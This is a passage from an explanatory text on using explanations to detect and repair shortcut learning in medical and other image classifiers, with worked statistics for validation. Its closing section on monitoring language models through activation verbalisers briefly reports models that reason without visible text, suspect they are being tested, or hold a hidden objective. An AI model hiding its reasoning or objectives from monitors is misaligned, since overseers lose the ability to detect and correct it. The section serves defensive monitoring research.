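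In the radiograph with two hospital markers, either marker is enough for the diagnosis, so each alone is an abductive explanation. The only contrastive explanation is the pair, which a test that changes one concept at a time would miss.

The concepts come from a vocabulary of 150 to 300 words. CLIP, the model that matches pictures with phrases, turns each word into a vector, and a linear map translates between CLIP's activations and those of the network under study. Erasing a set of concepts then takes one calculation and a pass through the rest of the network. Showing that one concept out of 300 is sufficient would require testing it with every combination of the other 299. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that restoring an erased concept never turns the network away from its original prediction, so a single test with all the others erased is enough. They report some experimental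 support for the assumption, but a concept that counts as evidence for another class could violate it.

An image can have thousands of explanations, but in most of the groups studied, such as all the correctly classified cars, ten or fewer explanations covered every image. The explanations that covered the most images usually contained one or two concepts. Some of the most common explanations were strange. For CLIP itself, they included "fairy" for satellite pictures of crops, and the combination of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea" for ships.

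A strange concept may reveal a shortcut, but it may also be an artifact of the erasure. Canizales and colleagues compared three erasure methods, including LEACE, and note that erasing one concept can alter the strength of others. Another of the methods, SPLiCE, rebuilds the activations from a few concepts, so it changes them even when it erases nothing. On one type of network, this rebuilding alone often changed the prediction, so they had to exclude SPLiCE for that type. Their own method, Ortho, alters only the part of the activations that the vocabulary can describe. If "hospital tag" is not in the vocabulary, most of the information about the tag could survive every erasure, and a set of concepts that appears sufficient may be sufficient only because that information remains.

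### Removing a shortcut from an image

A developer can avoid unnatural activations by changing the image itself. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) does this with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Its method, FastDiME, adds noise to a radiograph and then removes it, using the gradients of a separate classifier to steer the result towards "no pacemaker". It computes a mask as it runs to confine the change to a small area. FastDiME can also add a pacemaker. The developer then runs the model under test on the original and edited images and compares the outputs, which requires no access to that model's gradients.

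To check that the test detects shortcuts, Weng and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive images contained the shortcut. With 50% the data were balanced, so the shortcut did not predict the label. These are the average absolute changes in the classifier's confidence after adding or removing the shortcut:

| Shortcut and label | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
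| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Chest drain, collapsed lung | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Ruler marks, malignant skin lesion | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Smile, age | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

In every row the change grows with the bias in the training data, so the method detects reliance on the shortcut. But changing a pacemaker shifted the output of the classifier trained on balanced data by 0.12, almost as much as changing a chest drain shifted the output of the most biased one (0.13). A developer who measured 0.12 on a finished model could not tell from this number alone whether the model had a problem.

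The direction of the change helps reveal bias. For the balanced pacemaker classifier, the increases and decreases in confidence nearly cancelled out, leaving an average change of 0.02 or less. Removing a pacemaker lowered the most biased classifier's confidence by 0.40 on average, and adding one raised it by 0.26. The results were less clear for chest drains, where adding a drain raised the most biased classifier's confidence by 0.22 but removing one lowered it by only 0.04, perhaps because the edit left traces of the drain.

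An edit can also remove too much. If most patients with pacemakers have enlarged hearts, a generator trained on their radiographs may shrink the heart as it removes the pacemaker, and the classifier's response to the heart would then look like reliance on the pacemaker. Goyal and colleagues worried that their image generator could similarly add cars whenever they asked for bicycles. Weng and colleagues reduce the risk by using the mask and by training the classifier that steers the edits on data from only patients with the disease. That classifier then cannot use the disease to recognise a pacemaker. Some of their edits still changed more than the intended feature.

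Developers can check for this before they interpret the result. A radiologist who does not know which images were edited can measure the heart in both versions. Developers can also edit an irrelevant area of the same size to see how much the classifier responds to editing in general, much as DeGrave and colleagues compared swapped markers with swapped random patches. Where balanced data are available, developers can train a second classifier on them as another baseline. The original classifier's response is good evidence of a shortcut only if it is well above the second classifier's.

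## Repairing a model with the help of explanations

Once a test has shown that a model relies on a shortcut, the developer has to remove that reliance without damaging the rest of the model. Explanations can help identify the affected images and locate the artefact in them. Some methods also train the model until its explanations look right, which is riskier.

### Shortcuts found by clustering heatmaps

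A person who inspects heatmaps one at a time can easily miss a shortcut that affects only some images of one class. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps for a whole class into groups. (A "Clever Hans" predictor is one that succeeds by using a shortcut.)

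The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network. Each neuron divides its share of the score among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_k z_kj ) × R_j,

where R_j is the share of neuron j and z_ij is what neuron i contributed to it. For example, a neuron with a share of 6 that received 2 from one neuron and 1 from another passes back 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the class score.

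SpRAy shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups similar ones with spectral clustering. A large gap between neighbouring eigenvalues in this calculation indicates well-separated groups. A person then judges whether each group reflects a sensible strategy.

For one classifier of everyday photographs, SpRAy found four groups among the heatmaps for "horse". One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another the hurdles and other surroundings. The other two, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones, highlighted a source tag that appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed by editing images that the classifier relied on the tag. Removing the tag weakened the "horse" prediction considerably, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

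That classifier used an older technique, Fisher vectors. Removing the tag hardly affected a neural network trained for the same task, but that network used a different shortcut, the padding at the borders of the pictures. The developers had added the padding because the network accepted only square pictures, and for aeroplanes it was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. They noticed it after using SpRAy, and changing the padding strongly affected the output.

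### Dark corners in a commercial skin-cancer network

A developer who already suspects an artefact can test for it without a heatmap. Pictures taken through a dermoscope, the instrument doctors use to examine skin, can have dark corners. To measure how these affect Moleanalyzer-Pro, a commercial network, researchers took 233 images without dark corners and made three more versions of each, with small, medium and large dark corners. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues also investigate this artefact in *Dermoscopic dark corner artifacts removal*.

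Small and medium corners made little difference. With large corners, the share of benign lesions that the network classified correctly fell from 96.5% to 87.9%, which raised the number of false alarms among the 173 benign lesions from about 6 to about 21. A developer who checked only the AUC would have missed the problem. The AUC barely changed (0.961 before and 0.962 after) because it depends only on how the lesions rank, not on whether their scores cross the threshold for "malignant".

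The experiment shows that large dark corners change the output, but not why. The network may have learned to associate them with cancer, or it may respond badly to pictures with so much black. The two cases could need different repairs.

### Reveal to Revise, step by step

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, combined detection and repair in one cycle:

1. Find a weakness, from a cluster of unusual explanations or from a suspicious concept inside the network.
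2. Label the images that contain the artefact, train a CAV on them, and use it to locate the artefact in each image.
3. Correct the model.
4. Add the artefact to the test images, and measure both the accuracy and how much of the heatmap still falls on the artefact.
5. Repeat the cycle for the next weakness.

The two ways of finding a weakness can give different results. Pahde and colleagues examined a network that estimated children's bone age from hand radiographs. To find suspicious concepts, they collected the images in which each channel in a layer contributed most to the prediction. Some channels responded to the letter "L", a lead marker that radiologists place to identify the side of the body. The dataset's creators had scaled all hands to a similar size, so the marker looks larger beside a younger child's hand, and its size indicates the child's age. SpRAy produced no cluster for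 this shortcut.

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) later extended the cycle in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* and found that no single approach was best for every artefact. Images with rulers formed a cluster when they compared relevance scores from a deeper layer, but not when they compared heatmaps of the pixels. A change in brightness was easy to find by clustering images but hard to recognise from the example images for single channels. They also added noise to half of the heart recordings with one diagnosis. Looking for outliers did not reveal the noise, because the network normally used it, but dividing the recordings into typical groups did. In every case, a person still had to decide whether a group showed a shortcut or a rare but valid sign of disease.

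For the labelling step, the developer needs only a few examples of the artefact to train an initial CAV. The developer then ranks the remaining images by a · v, where a is an image's activations and v is the CAV, and a person checks those with the highest values. Each round of corrected labels gives a better CAV. This process found images with rulers and pacemakers that earlier annotators had missed. The quality of the ranking depends heavily on the layer. For pacemakers in one network, its AUC was 0.70 in an early layer and 0.98 in a later one.

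To locate the artefact, the method multiplies the activations by the CAV entry by entry and uses LRP to pass the results back to the pixels. Activations of (4, 1, 3) and a CAV of (0.6, 0, 0.8) give (2.4, 0, 2.4), so only the first and third activations contribute to the map. This worked fairly well for a small timestamp, with up to 74% of the map falling on the timestamp. For a black circle that imitated the view through a microscope, the map covered only the circle's edge. If the CAV is entangled with another concept, the labels, the map and the correction can all be wrong as a result.

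### Correcting the activations or the training loss

The simplest correction changes the activations while the model runs and needs no retraining. Projective class artefact compensation (P-ClArC) sets the strength of the artefact to the average for images without it:

a′ = a − (a · v − m) × v,

where v has length 1 and m is the average of a · v over images without the artefact. Suppose a = (5, 5), v = (0.6, 0.8) and m = 2. Then a · v is 7, so the method subtracts 5 × v = (3, 4) and leaves (2, 1). If the second activation also helps the network to recognise the ragged edge of a melanoma, the correction has just reduced that evidence from 5 to 1. Pahde and colleagues call this collateral damage. A "reactive" version limits it by correcting only images that meet a condition, for example that the CAV detects the artefact.

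Retraining with a penalty is the alternative. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) adds a term to the usual training loss:

loss = classification loss + λ × Σ (∂ log p / ∂xᵢ)²,

where p is the predicted probability, the sum runs over the pixels of the artefact, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can reduce this loss by becoming less sensitive to those pixels. The method needs a mask of the artefact in every affected image, so it cannot correct for a change in brightness, which has no location. A variant called RR-ClArC avoids masks by penalising the square of the directional derivative along the CAV, the same derivative whose sign TCAV counts.

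### Repairs to planted text and real artefacts

In the 2023 experiments, Pahde and colleagues planted a line of text in skin images of one class and retrained only the last layers of each network. The table gives results for RRR and, for one network, A-ClArC. During retraining, A-ClArC adds the artefact's direction to the activations of all images, so that the artefact no longer predicts the class.

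| Network | Correction | Share of heatmap on the text | Accuracy with text on every image | Accuracy on original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | None | 76.3% | 19.1% | 86.9% |
| VGG-16 | RRR | 12.0% | 32.4% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-18 | None | 37.6% | 35.6% | 89.5% |
| ResNet-18 | RRR | 16.9% | 75.7% | 84.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 63.9% | 30.2% | 90.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | RRR | 24.6% | 65.9% | 89.8% |
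| EfficientNet-B0 | A-ClArC | 65.6% | 79.4% | 87.3% |

The heatmap does not reliably show which repairs worked. After RRR, only 12% of VGG-16's heatmap fell on the text, yet the network still misclassified two-thirds of the images that had text on them. A-ClArC repaired EfficientNet-B0 better than RRR did, although it slightly increased the share of the network's heatmap that fell on the text.

Pahde and colleagues also ran three rounds of RRR on VGG-16 for real artefacts, first skin markings, then plasters, then rulers. They kept the earlier penalties in place so that the network would not relearn an old shortcut. The share of the heatmap on plasters fell from 45.5% to 15.7%, and on rulers from 24.2% to 8.5%. Accuracy on images with artefacts pasted in rose by only about three percentage points for plasters and for rulers, and by less than one for skin markings. Accuracy on the original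 images stayed at about 80%. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, since a pasted plaster can cover the lesion.

### Four medical datasets and three architectures

The 2025 study used skin images, endoscopy images of the gut, chest radiographs and electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). For the images, Pahde and colleagues trained three architectures: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. They planted one artefact in each dataset. In the skin images it was the black microscope circle, which they added to 20% of the melanomas. Each cell below gives accuracy on ordinary skin images, then accuracy when every image has the circle:

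| Correction | VGG16 | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85, 0.25 | 0.87, 0.28 | 0.81, 0.27 |
| RRR | 0.82, 0.73 | 0.84, 0.51 | 0.77, 0.59 |
| RR-ClArC | 0.82, 0.64 | 0.86, 0.76 | 0.81, 0.31 |
| P-ClArC | 0.42, 0.58 | 0.82, 0.59 | 0.81, 0.30 |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 0.84, 0.59 | 0.87, 0.60 | 0.81, 0.30 |

No correction was best for all three models. RR-ClArC brought ResNet50 most of the way back to its ordinary accuracy but hardly helped the transformer, which only RRR improved substantially. The RRR figures rely on exact masks of the circle. With masks computed from the CAV, VGG16 did about as well (0.70 to 0.73), but ResNet50 reached only 0.43 or 0.44.

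P-ClArC halved VGG16's accuracy on ordinary skin images, from 0.85 to 0.42. It also lowered ResNet50's accuracy from 0.97 to 0.83 on ordinary endoscopy images and from 0.81 to 0.72 on ordinary radiographs. The reactive version avoided nearly all of this loss. RR-ClArC raised ResNet50's accuracy from 0.62 to 0.96 when every endoscopy image had a timestamp, and from 0.44 to 0.79 when every radiograph was brightened, without lowering its accuracy on ordinary images.

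Overall accuracy can change little when a model has a fault or when the fault is repaired. For the ECGs, accuracy rose only from 0.94 to 0.96, but the rate at which the planted noise caused false diagnoses of one heart condition fell from 43% to 2% with P-ClArC and to 9% with RR-ClArC.

The transformer results show that a repair can look successful when it is measured only by the quantity it optimises, even if accuracy barely improves. RR-ClArC reduced the measured sensitivity along the CAV to 0.00 on all three image datasets, but accuracy on images with the artefact only went from 0.27 to 0.31 for skin and from 0.25 to 0.31 for radiographs, and stayed at 0.42 for endoscopy.

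### Training on the object or on the heatmap

In explanation-guided training, a person marks the part of each image that should matter, and the training loss uses these masks. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether this changes what a model relies on or only how its explanations look. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to name the item, one of ten classes. One training set had no shortcut, and each of the others contained one of these three:

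- a coloured patch in the upper left corner;
- a type of background that usually accompanied the class;
- a colour tint over the whole image.

The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. One test set had the same correlation as the training images. In the other, the shortcut was random, so a network that relied on it would do badly there. As the correlation got stronger, a ResNet18 with no guidance did better on the first test set and worse on the second, which confirms that it had learned the shortcuts.

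Dembinsky and colleagues compared four additions to the training loss. Two of them change the images:

- Sufficiency also trains the network on copies that show only the object, with everything else replaced by the average colour.
- Uncertainty covers the object and trains the network to give all ten classes the same probability.

The other two act on the heatmap, which is the plain gradient with its absolute values scaled to add up to 1:

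- Invariance penalises the share of the heatmap outside the object.
- Alignment penalises 1 minus the cosine similarity between the heatmap and the object's mask.

Sufficiency repaired the networks best. It raised accuracy on the test set with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while the two heatmap penalties raised it by at most 1.6. The gains were largest for patches and for strongly correlated backgrounds. They were smaller and less consistent for the tint, because cutting out the object does not remove the tint from it. Uncertainty rarely helped, and combining all four additions was not reliably better than using one. None of them made much difference when the training data contained no shortcut.

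Accuracy on the test set with the original correlation often fell, which is not in itself a defect because using the shortcut improves accuracy on that set. The gains may be slightly overstated because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty based on accuracy on the random test set. A developer would need similar data, in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label, to do the same.

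To find out what the networks relied on, they also tested them on images with only the object and images with only the shortcut, and calculated

preference = accuracy from the object alone − accuracy from the shortcut alone.

A network that correctly classifies 40% of images showing only the object and 90% of images showing only the patch has a preference of −0.5. Sufficiency produced the most reliable shift towards the object, again for patches and strongly correlated backgrounds. Part of that shift is expected, because Sufficiency trains on the same kind of object-only image that the test uses. The lower accuracy on shortcut-only images and the gain on the random test set are more independent evidence.

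The heatmap penalties did better only on plausibility, which Dembinsky and colleagues measured as the share of the heatmap inside the object. This share rose by up to 14 points on average. The increase was clearest for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP. The gradient-free methods are therefore a somewhat more independent check on a network trained to produce good gradient maps.

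Changing the data can also work without marking the whole object. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) describes a repair that ranks learned concepts by how much they overlap with a watermark in 500 training images, then removes about the top 5%. The resulting model consistently outperformed the contaminated model and came close to one trained on clean data. The developer still has to know that the watermark exists and where it is.

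### Why a better heatmap does not prove a repair

Invariance and the plausibility score measure almost the same thing. If 70% of a gradient map lies on the object, the plausibility score is 0.70 and the penalty is 0.30, so reducing the penalty raises the score by definition. Before a network is trained to reduce the penalty, a heatmap concentrated on the object is at least weak evidence that the network uses the object. Afterwards, it may show only that the training changed the heatmap. Dembinsky and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

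A network could also keep the penalty low while still using the shortcut, because the gradient at a hospital tag can be 0 even when removing the tag would change the output. Dembinsky and colleagues did not check whether their networks did this.

A faithfulness score does not settle the matter either. Dembinsky and colleagues removed pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first, and computed

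score = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³.

Here n is the number of steps. Mᵢ is 1 if the prediction is still unchanged after step i in the first order, and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is defined the same way for the second order. Early steps count most. With 20 steps, the first has a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 0.17. When backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, Sufficiency improved accuracy and the preference for the object, but the faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods.

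Combining all four additions gave a similar result for the strongest patch shortcut. Accuracy rose, the network relied more on the object, and the heatmaps shifted towards the object but became less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had shifted the heatmaps more than the network's behaviour. The unrepaired network's heatmaps could be very faithful because they correctly marked the patch it was using. A high faithfulness score means that the heatmap describes the network well, whether or not the network itself is good.

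These experiments used artificial images and only one kind of heatmap as the training target, so the balance could be different for real medical artefacts. Dembinsky and colleagues do not reject heatmap penalties altogether. They point to work on detecting cracks in metal, where the target maps came from the physics of the material instead of a person's outline. Even then, the developer has to test the repair with a measure that the training did not optimise, such as the spurious score, which counts the predictions that change when the artefact is added.

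## Building the methods into a validation pipeline

After a repair, the developer has to retest the model with a measure that the training did not optimise, and has to plan for this early. Otherwise the search and the repair may use up every suitable image and explanation method. A pipeline divides the validation loop into stages, and the developer sets a rule for each stage in advance.

| Stage | Method | Access | Cost | What moves the model on |
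|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests | Accuracy on held-out images, at other sites and by patient group | Outputs | One forward pass per image | It meets the targets |
| Search for suspects | Heatmaps, clusters of heatmaps, concept scores | Outputs for RISE, activations and gradients for TCAV | Up to thousands of passes per image | A ranked list of suspects |
| Written hypothesis | An "if A, then B" statement with a limit | Search results | Staff time | A colleague could run the test from the text alone |
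| Behavioural test | Adding, removing or swapping the feature, plus a control edit | Outputs and fresh images | About three passes per image, plus the editing | The result is precise enough to compare with the limit |
| Decision | Comparing the result with the limit | Test results | Almost nothing | Below the limit, to monitoring; above it, to repair |
| Repair | Changing the data, the activations or the training loss | Weights, usually training data | Up to full retraining | Ordinary accuracy holds up |
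| Retest | A method that the repair did not use | Outputs and more fresh images | As for the behavioural test | The result is below the limit |
| Monitoring | Accuracy by site, repeated tests, checks on activations | Outputs, sometimes activations | Continuous | An alarm sends the model back to the hypothesis stage |

The developer uses explanations to find features the model may wrongly rely on, and behavioural tests to check whether it does. The tests are needed because, by the impossibility theorem, a feature can have an attribution of zero even though the model relies on it. They also measure what the developer cares about, such as how often a hospital tag changes the diagnosis, with a calculable margin of error. Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes a similar view of its field in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), where it commits to measuring progress with empirical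 feedback.

The developer should run the behavioural tests even if no shortcuts are suspected, because heatmaps and concept scores can miss a shortcut such as a blurred background. The tests should also cover artefacts that are common in the field, such as tags, tubes and pacemakers in radiographs.

### Searching without drowning in false alarms

The following example and its numbers are invented. A hospital is considering a network that assigns each chest radiograph to one of ten classes, including pneumonia. In ordinary tests, the network did well at the site where its developer trained it and somewhat worse at a second hospital.

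The developer begins the search with RISE. Using 4,000 masks for each of 1,000 radiographs takes 4 million forward passes. These would take a little over an hour on a computer that processes 1,000 images per second, or cost $4,000 through a vendor's interface that charges a tenth of a cent per image. HSIC with 764 masks per radiograph would need 764,000 passes, and the developer could run fewer still by starting with the images that the network got wrong.

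The developer also computes TCAV scores for 40 concepts and all ten classes, which makes 400 tests. At the usual significance level of 0.05, about 20 of them will give false positives if no concept matters. Testing each concept in four layers would make 1,600 tests and about 80 false positives.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. A concept then counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/400 = 0.000125, and the chance of even one false alarm is at most 5%. For tests that shuffle the data, 1,000 shuffles are too few, because the smallest possible p-value is then about 0.001. Getting below the threshold takes about 8,000 shuffles.

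At the search stage, a milder correction is usually better, because a false alarm costs only one unnecessary behavioural test. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

p ≤ 0.05 × rank / 400,

and flags it together with all the smaller ones. If the 12th smallest p-value is 0.0014 and no later one qualifies, the procedure flags 12 concepts, since the threshold at that rank is 0.0015. On average, no more than about 5% of the flagged concepts are false alarms, as long as the tests are independent or related in certain common ways.

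Neither correction helps if a CAV is entangled with another concept.

### Semantic match: testing what a heatmap seems to show

Several of the RISE maps are bright in the corner with the hospital tag. A developer who expected this may remember those maps and overlook the rest, which is confirmation bias. Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, describe a clinician who sees a heatmap highlight fat in the liver and assumes that the network has learned to recognise fatty liver. They propose a procedure for checking whether explanations have a semantic match, meaning that they correspond to the concept a person sees in them.

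The developer writes a hypothesis of the form "if A, then B", where A specifies the inputs and B what their explanations should look like. For example: if a radiograph has a tag and the network predicts pneumonia, at least 30% of the attribution lies on the tag. Three numbers then describe how well the explanations fit:

- Validity is the share of inputs satisfying A whose explanations satisfy B.
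- Median distance is how far the explanations typically are from that of a reference input that satisfies the hypothesis.
- AUC is how well this distance separates the inputs that satisfy the hypothesis from those that do not.

Suppose that in five such radiographs the tag receives 60%, 55%, 50%, 10% and 5% of the attribution. The validity is 3/5. If the first radiograph is the reference, the distances are 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.55, so the median is 0.10. The AUC must be 1 because the reference has the highest share, which puts every image above 30% closer to it than any image below 30%. Validity and median distance are more informative in a case like this.

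Cinà and colleagues tried the procedure on two language models with a known difference. Both find the answer to a question in a passage of text, but the first model was trained only on passages with the answer in the first sentence. In many passages, the first sentence accounted for about half of the total SHAP values for this model, but mostly around 10% for the second. The first model's explanations were also much more similar to each other, so the procedure correctly distinguished the two models.

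A second experiment is harder to interpret. A network classified the red shape in a picture as big or small compared with the other shapes, with 91.5% accuracy. Only the red, the biggest and the smallest shape determine the answer, but together they tended to receive less than half of the attribution. Cinà and colleagues conclude that the network relies on spurious correlations. That may be true, but a network has to compare all the shapes to find the biggest, so we should expect the others to receive some attribution.

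The choice of distance also matters. In an experiment with three numerical features, the median distance fell from 0.20 to 0.09 when Cinà and colleagues left out a feature irrelevant to the hypothesis. A developer who can adjust the distance and the 30% threshold after seeing the results can still find the expected pattern, so the written hypothesis should specify both. It should also include a comparison, for instance that the same corner receives little attribution in images without a tag.

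The procedure guards against misreading a set of heatmaps, but it assumes that the heatmaps are reasonably faithful, as Cinà and colleagues acknowledge. A match strengthens the suspicion that the model relies on the tag, but the test of pasting the tag onto other images is still necessary.

### Reporting the choices behind a heatmap

A developer can also reach the expected result by trying several explanation methods and keeping the most convincing one. This is easy to do because the methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

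Their remedy is a ten-item reporting checklist, which asks studies to state the assumptions behind an attribution. They group these assumptions into five choices. No method involves all five, but each involves at least one. For the RISE maps in the example, a developer could write:

| Choice | What it settles | Entry for the RISE maps |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | Hidden areas fade to black |
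| Reference | What the prediction is compared with | No separate reference image |
| Path | The route from the reference to the input | Does not apply |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby | 4,000 random 7 × 7 masks with soft edges, each cell visible half the time |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the network | Does not apply |

With this record, someone else can repeat the analysis or object to its choices, such as the use of black as the fill-in. Concept scores need a similar record of the probe images, the layers, the number of runs and the accuracy of each CAV. A complete record makes it harder to choose the method after seeing the results, though the attribution may still be wrong.

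### Testing the tag

The behavioural test uses the network's output instead of its heatmaps. The hypothesis is that pasting the tag onto radiographs for which the network does not predict pneumonia changes the prediction to pneumonia in fewer than 2% of cases. The limit depends on the consequences. If the hospital expects 10,000 tagged radiographs a year from patients without pneumonia, a rate of 2% would mean up to 200 false diagnoses.

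The developer takes 500 radiographs that played no part in the search, each from a different patient. Fresh images matter because the tag became the leading suspect by standing out on the old ones, and part of that may have been luck. Pasting the tag changes 430 of the 500 predictions to pneumonia. This is a rate of 0.86, with a 95% interval of

0.86 ± 1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14 / 500) = 0.86 ± 0.03,

or about 0.83 to 0.89. It is the spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues, and also a causal concept effect in which the output is simply "pneumonia" or "not pneumonia". With several radiographs per patient, the results would be less independent and the true interval wider.

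A plain grey patch of the same size changes only 5 of the 500 predictions, so the network responds to the tag and hardly at all to the pasting. The test takes 1,500 forward passes, for the originals and two edited versions of each. The RISE search took over 2,600 times as many.

The decision depends on where the interval lies. If all of it is above the limit, as here, the developer repairs the model. If all of it is below, the model moves on to the next stage. If the limit falls inside the interval, the developer tests more images. For example, six changes in 300 images would give a rate of 2% but an interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%, which is too wide to show whether the true rate is above the limit.

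### Retesting after the repair

The developer could choose any of the corrections in the Reveal to Revise cycle. If the developer retrains the network with a penalty on the gradient at the tag, a gradient heatmap is useless for the retest, but pasting the tag still works. If the developer instead trains the network on images with pasted tags, the retest needs tags of other designs in other positions, since the network may have learned to ignore only the tags it was trained on.

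On 300 fresh radiographs, pasting the tag now changes no predictions. If the tag's true rate of changing predictions were p, the chance of seeing no changes would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.01. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, which meets the 2% limit. When no predictions change, dividing 3 by the number of images gives approximately this upper bound. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 images with no changes.

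One change in 300 would have raised the bound to about 1.6%, which is still acceptable. Repeated testing is a bigger problem. A network with a true rate of 1% has a 5% chance of showing no changes in 300 images, but if the developer tests five such versions, the chance that at least one shows none is about 22%. The developer should report how many versions failed and test each one on new images.

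The result applies only to one kind of tag on images like those tested. A tag could still raise the pneumonia score without changing the predicted class, so the developer should also record the change in score. The developer should then repeat the ordinary tests, in case the repair damaged something else.

### Monitoring a classifier in use

After deployment, new scanners, new tags and different patients can introduce shortcuts that no earlier test covered. The hospital can track accuracy by site as confirmed diagnoses arrive and repeat the pasting test whenever the equipment changes.

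Explaining every prediction with RISE would multiply the computation by 4,000. A check with a CAV needs much less, because the network already computes the activations and the check adds only one dot product per image. The check could count how many radiographs contain a tag, and raise an alarm if that number suddenly rises or if the network diagnoses pneumonia in tagged images far more often than before. Sicker patients could cause the same pattern, so an alarm leads to a new hypothesis that needs testing.

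### Translating a language model's activations into text

Language models do more varied things than classifiers, and a monitor cannot have a CAV for every possible fault. Most monitors therefore read a model's outputs and written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the AI company Anthropic expects this kind of monitoring to become less effective as models improve, because more of their reasoning may take place without appearing in the text. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

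Monitors can instead read a model's activations, for example by translating them into text. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these monitors. Anthropic does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence, but they can already help catch problems that a monitor reading only the model's text might miss. The UK's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new, with limits that researchers do not yet understand well.

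Anthropic has published one tool for translating activations in detail. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbaliser receives the activations at one token (a word or part of a word) and describes them in a few sentences. The reconstructor sees only this description and tries to recover the activations. Training rewards the pair for a small reconstruction error, and the usual measure of success is

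variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation).

The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8. An SAE is limited to a fixed list of features, whereas a verbaliser can write anything.

However, the training does not require the descriptions to be true, so, as with SAEs, a good reconstruction does not prove that the description is accurate. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an experiment published on the Alignment Forum, trained such a pair twice for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Before the main training, a verbaliser learns from example descriptions written by another model. One verbaliser started from sensible examples and the other from deliberately false ones. They ended with almost the same variance explained (0.70 and 0.68), but a lenient grader accepted only 7.6% of the first verbaliser's claims about the text and 0.7% of the second's.

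Anthropic's verbaliser for a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, is more accurate. The same post reports its accuracy as 64% for claims about a text's theme, 28% for claims about people or things in the text, and 24% for details. These figures cover only claims that a grader could check against the text, and nobody can check claims about a model's intentions that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims which recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so they rely on recurring themes and ignore isolated details.

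A verbaliser might also guess from the surrounding text instead of reading the activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports evidence against this from an experiment on copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without ever saying it. Given the same text, a verbaliser trained only on the original model produced a different answer for each of three copies, which it could not have done from the text alone. The result also suggests that a developer may not need a new verbaliser to retest a model after every repair. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives reason for caution, citing work in which the explanations reflected the verbaliser's own processing rather than the monitored model's. The method in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) is meant to prevent this. It turns the activations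 back into text, and a separate model then answers questions from that text alone.

A verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each token it explains, which limits how much a monitor can cover. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript. Explaining only a sample of the tokens can miss evidence. In one safety test, a model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but descriptions of 50 randomly chosen tokens often showed no sign of this suspicion. The choice of layer also affects what the descriptions reveal. When the same researchers examined a model with a hidden objective, descriptions from a layer near the middle revealed the objective, but those from a later layer did not.

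Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 transcripts contains a problem, and a monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 4% of the rest. In 100,000 transcripts, it would catch 90 of the 100 problems and raise 3,996 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. The alarms can still help reviewers decide which transcripts to examine more closely, but the 10 missed problems are a reason to have other safeguards.

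### When an explanation should count as evidence

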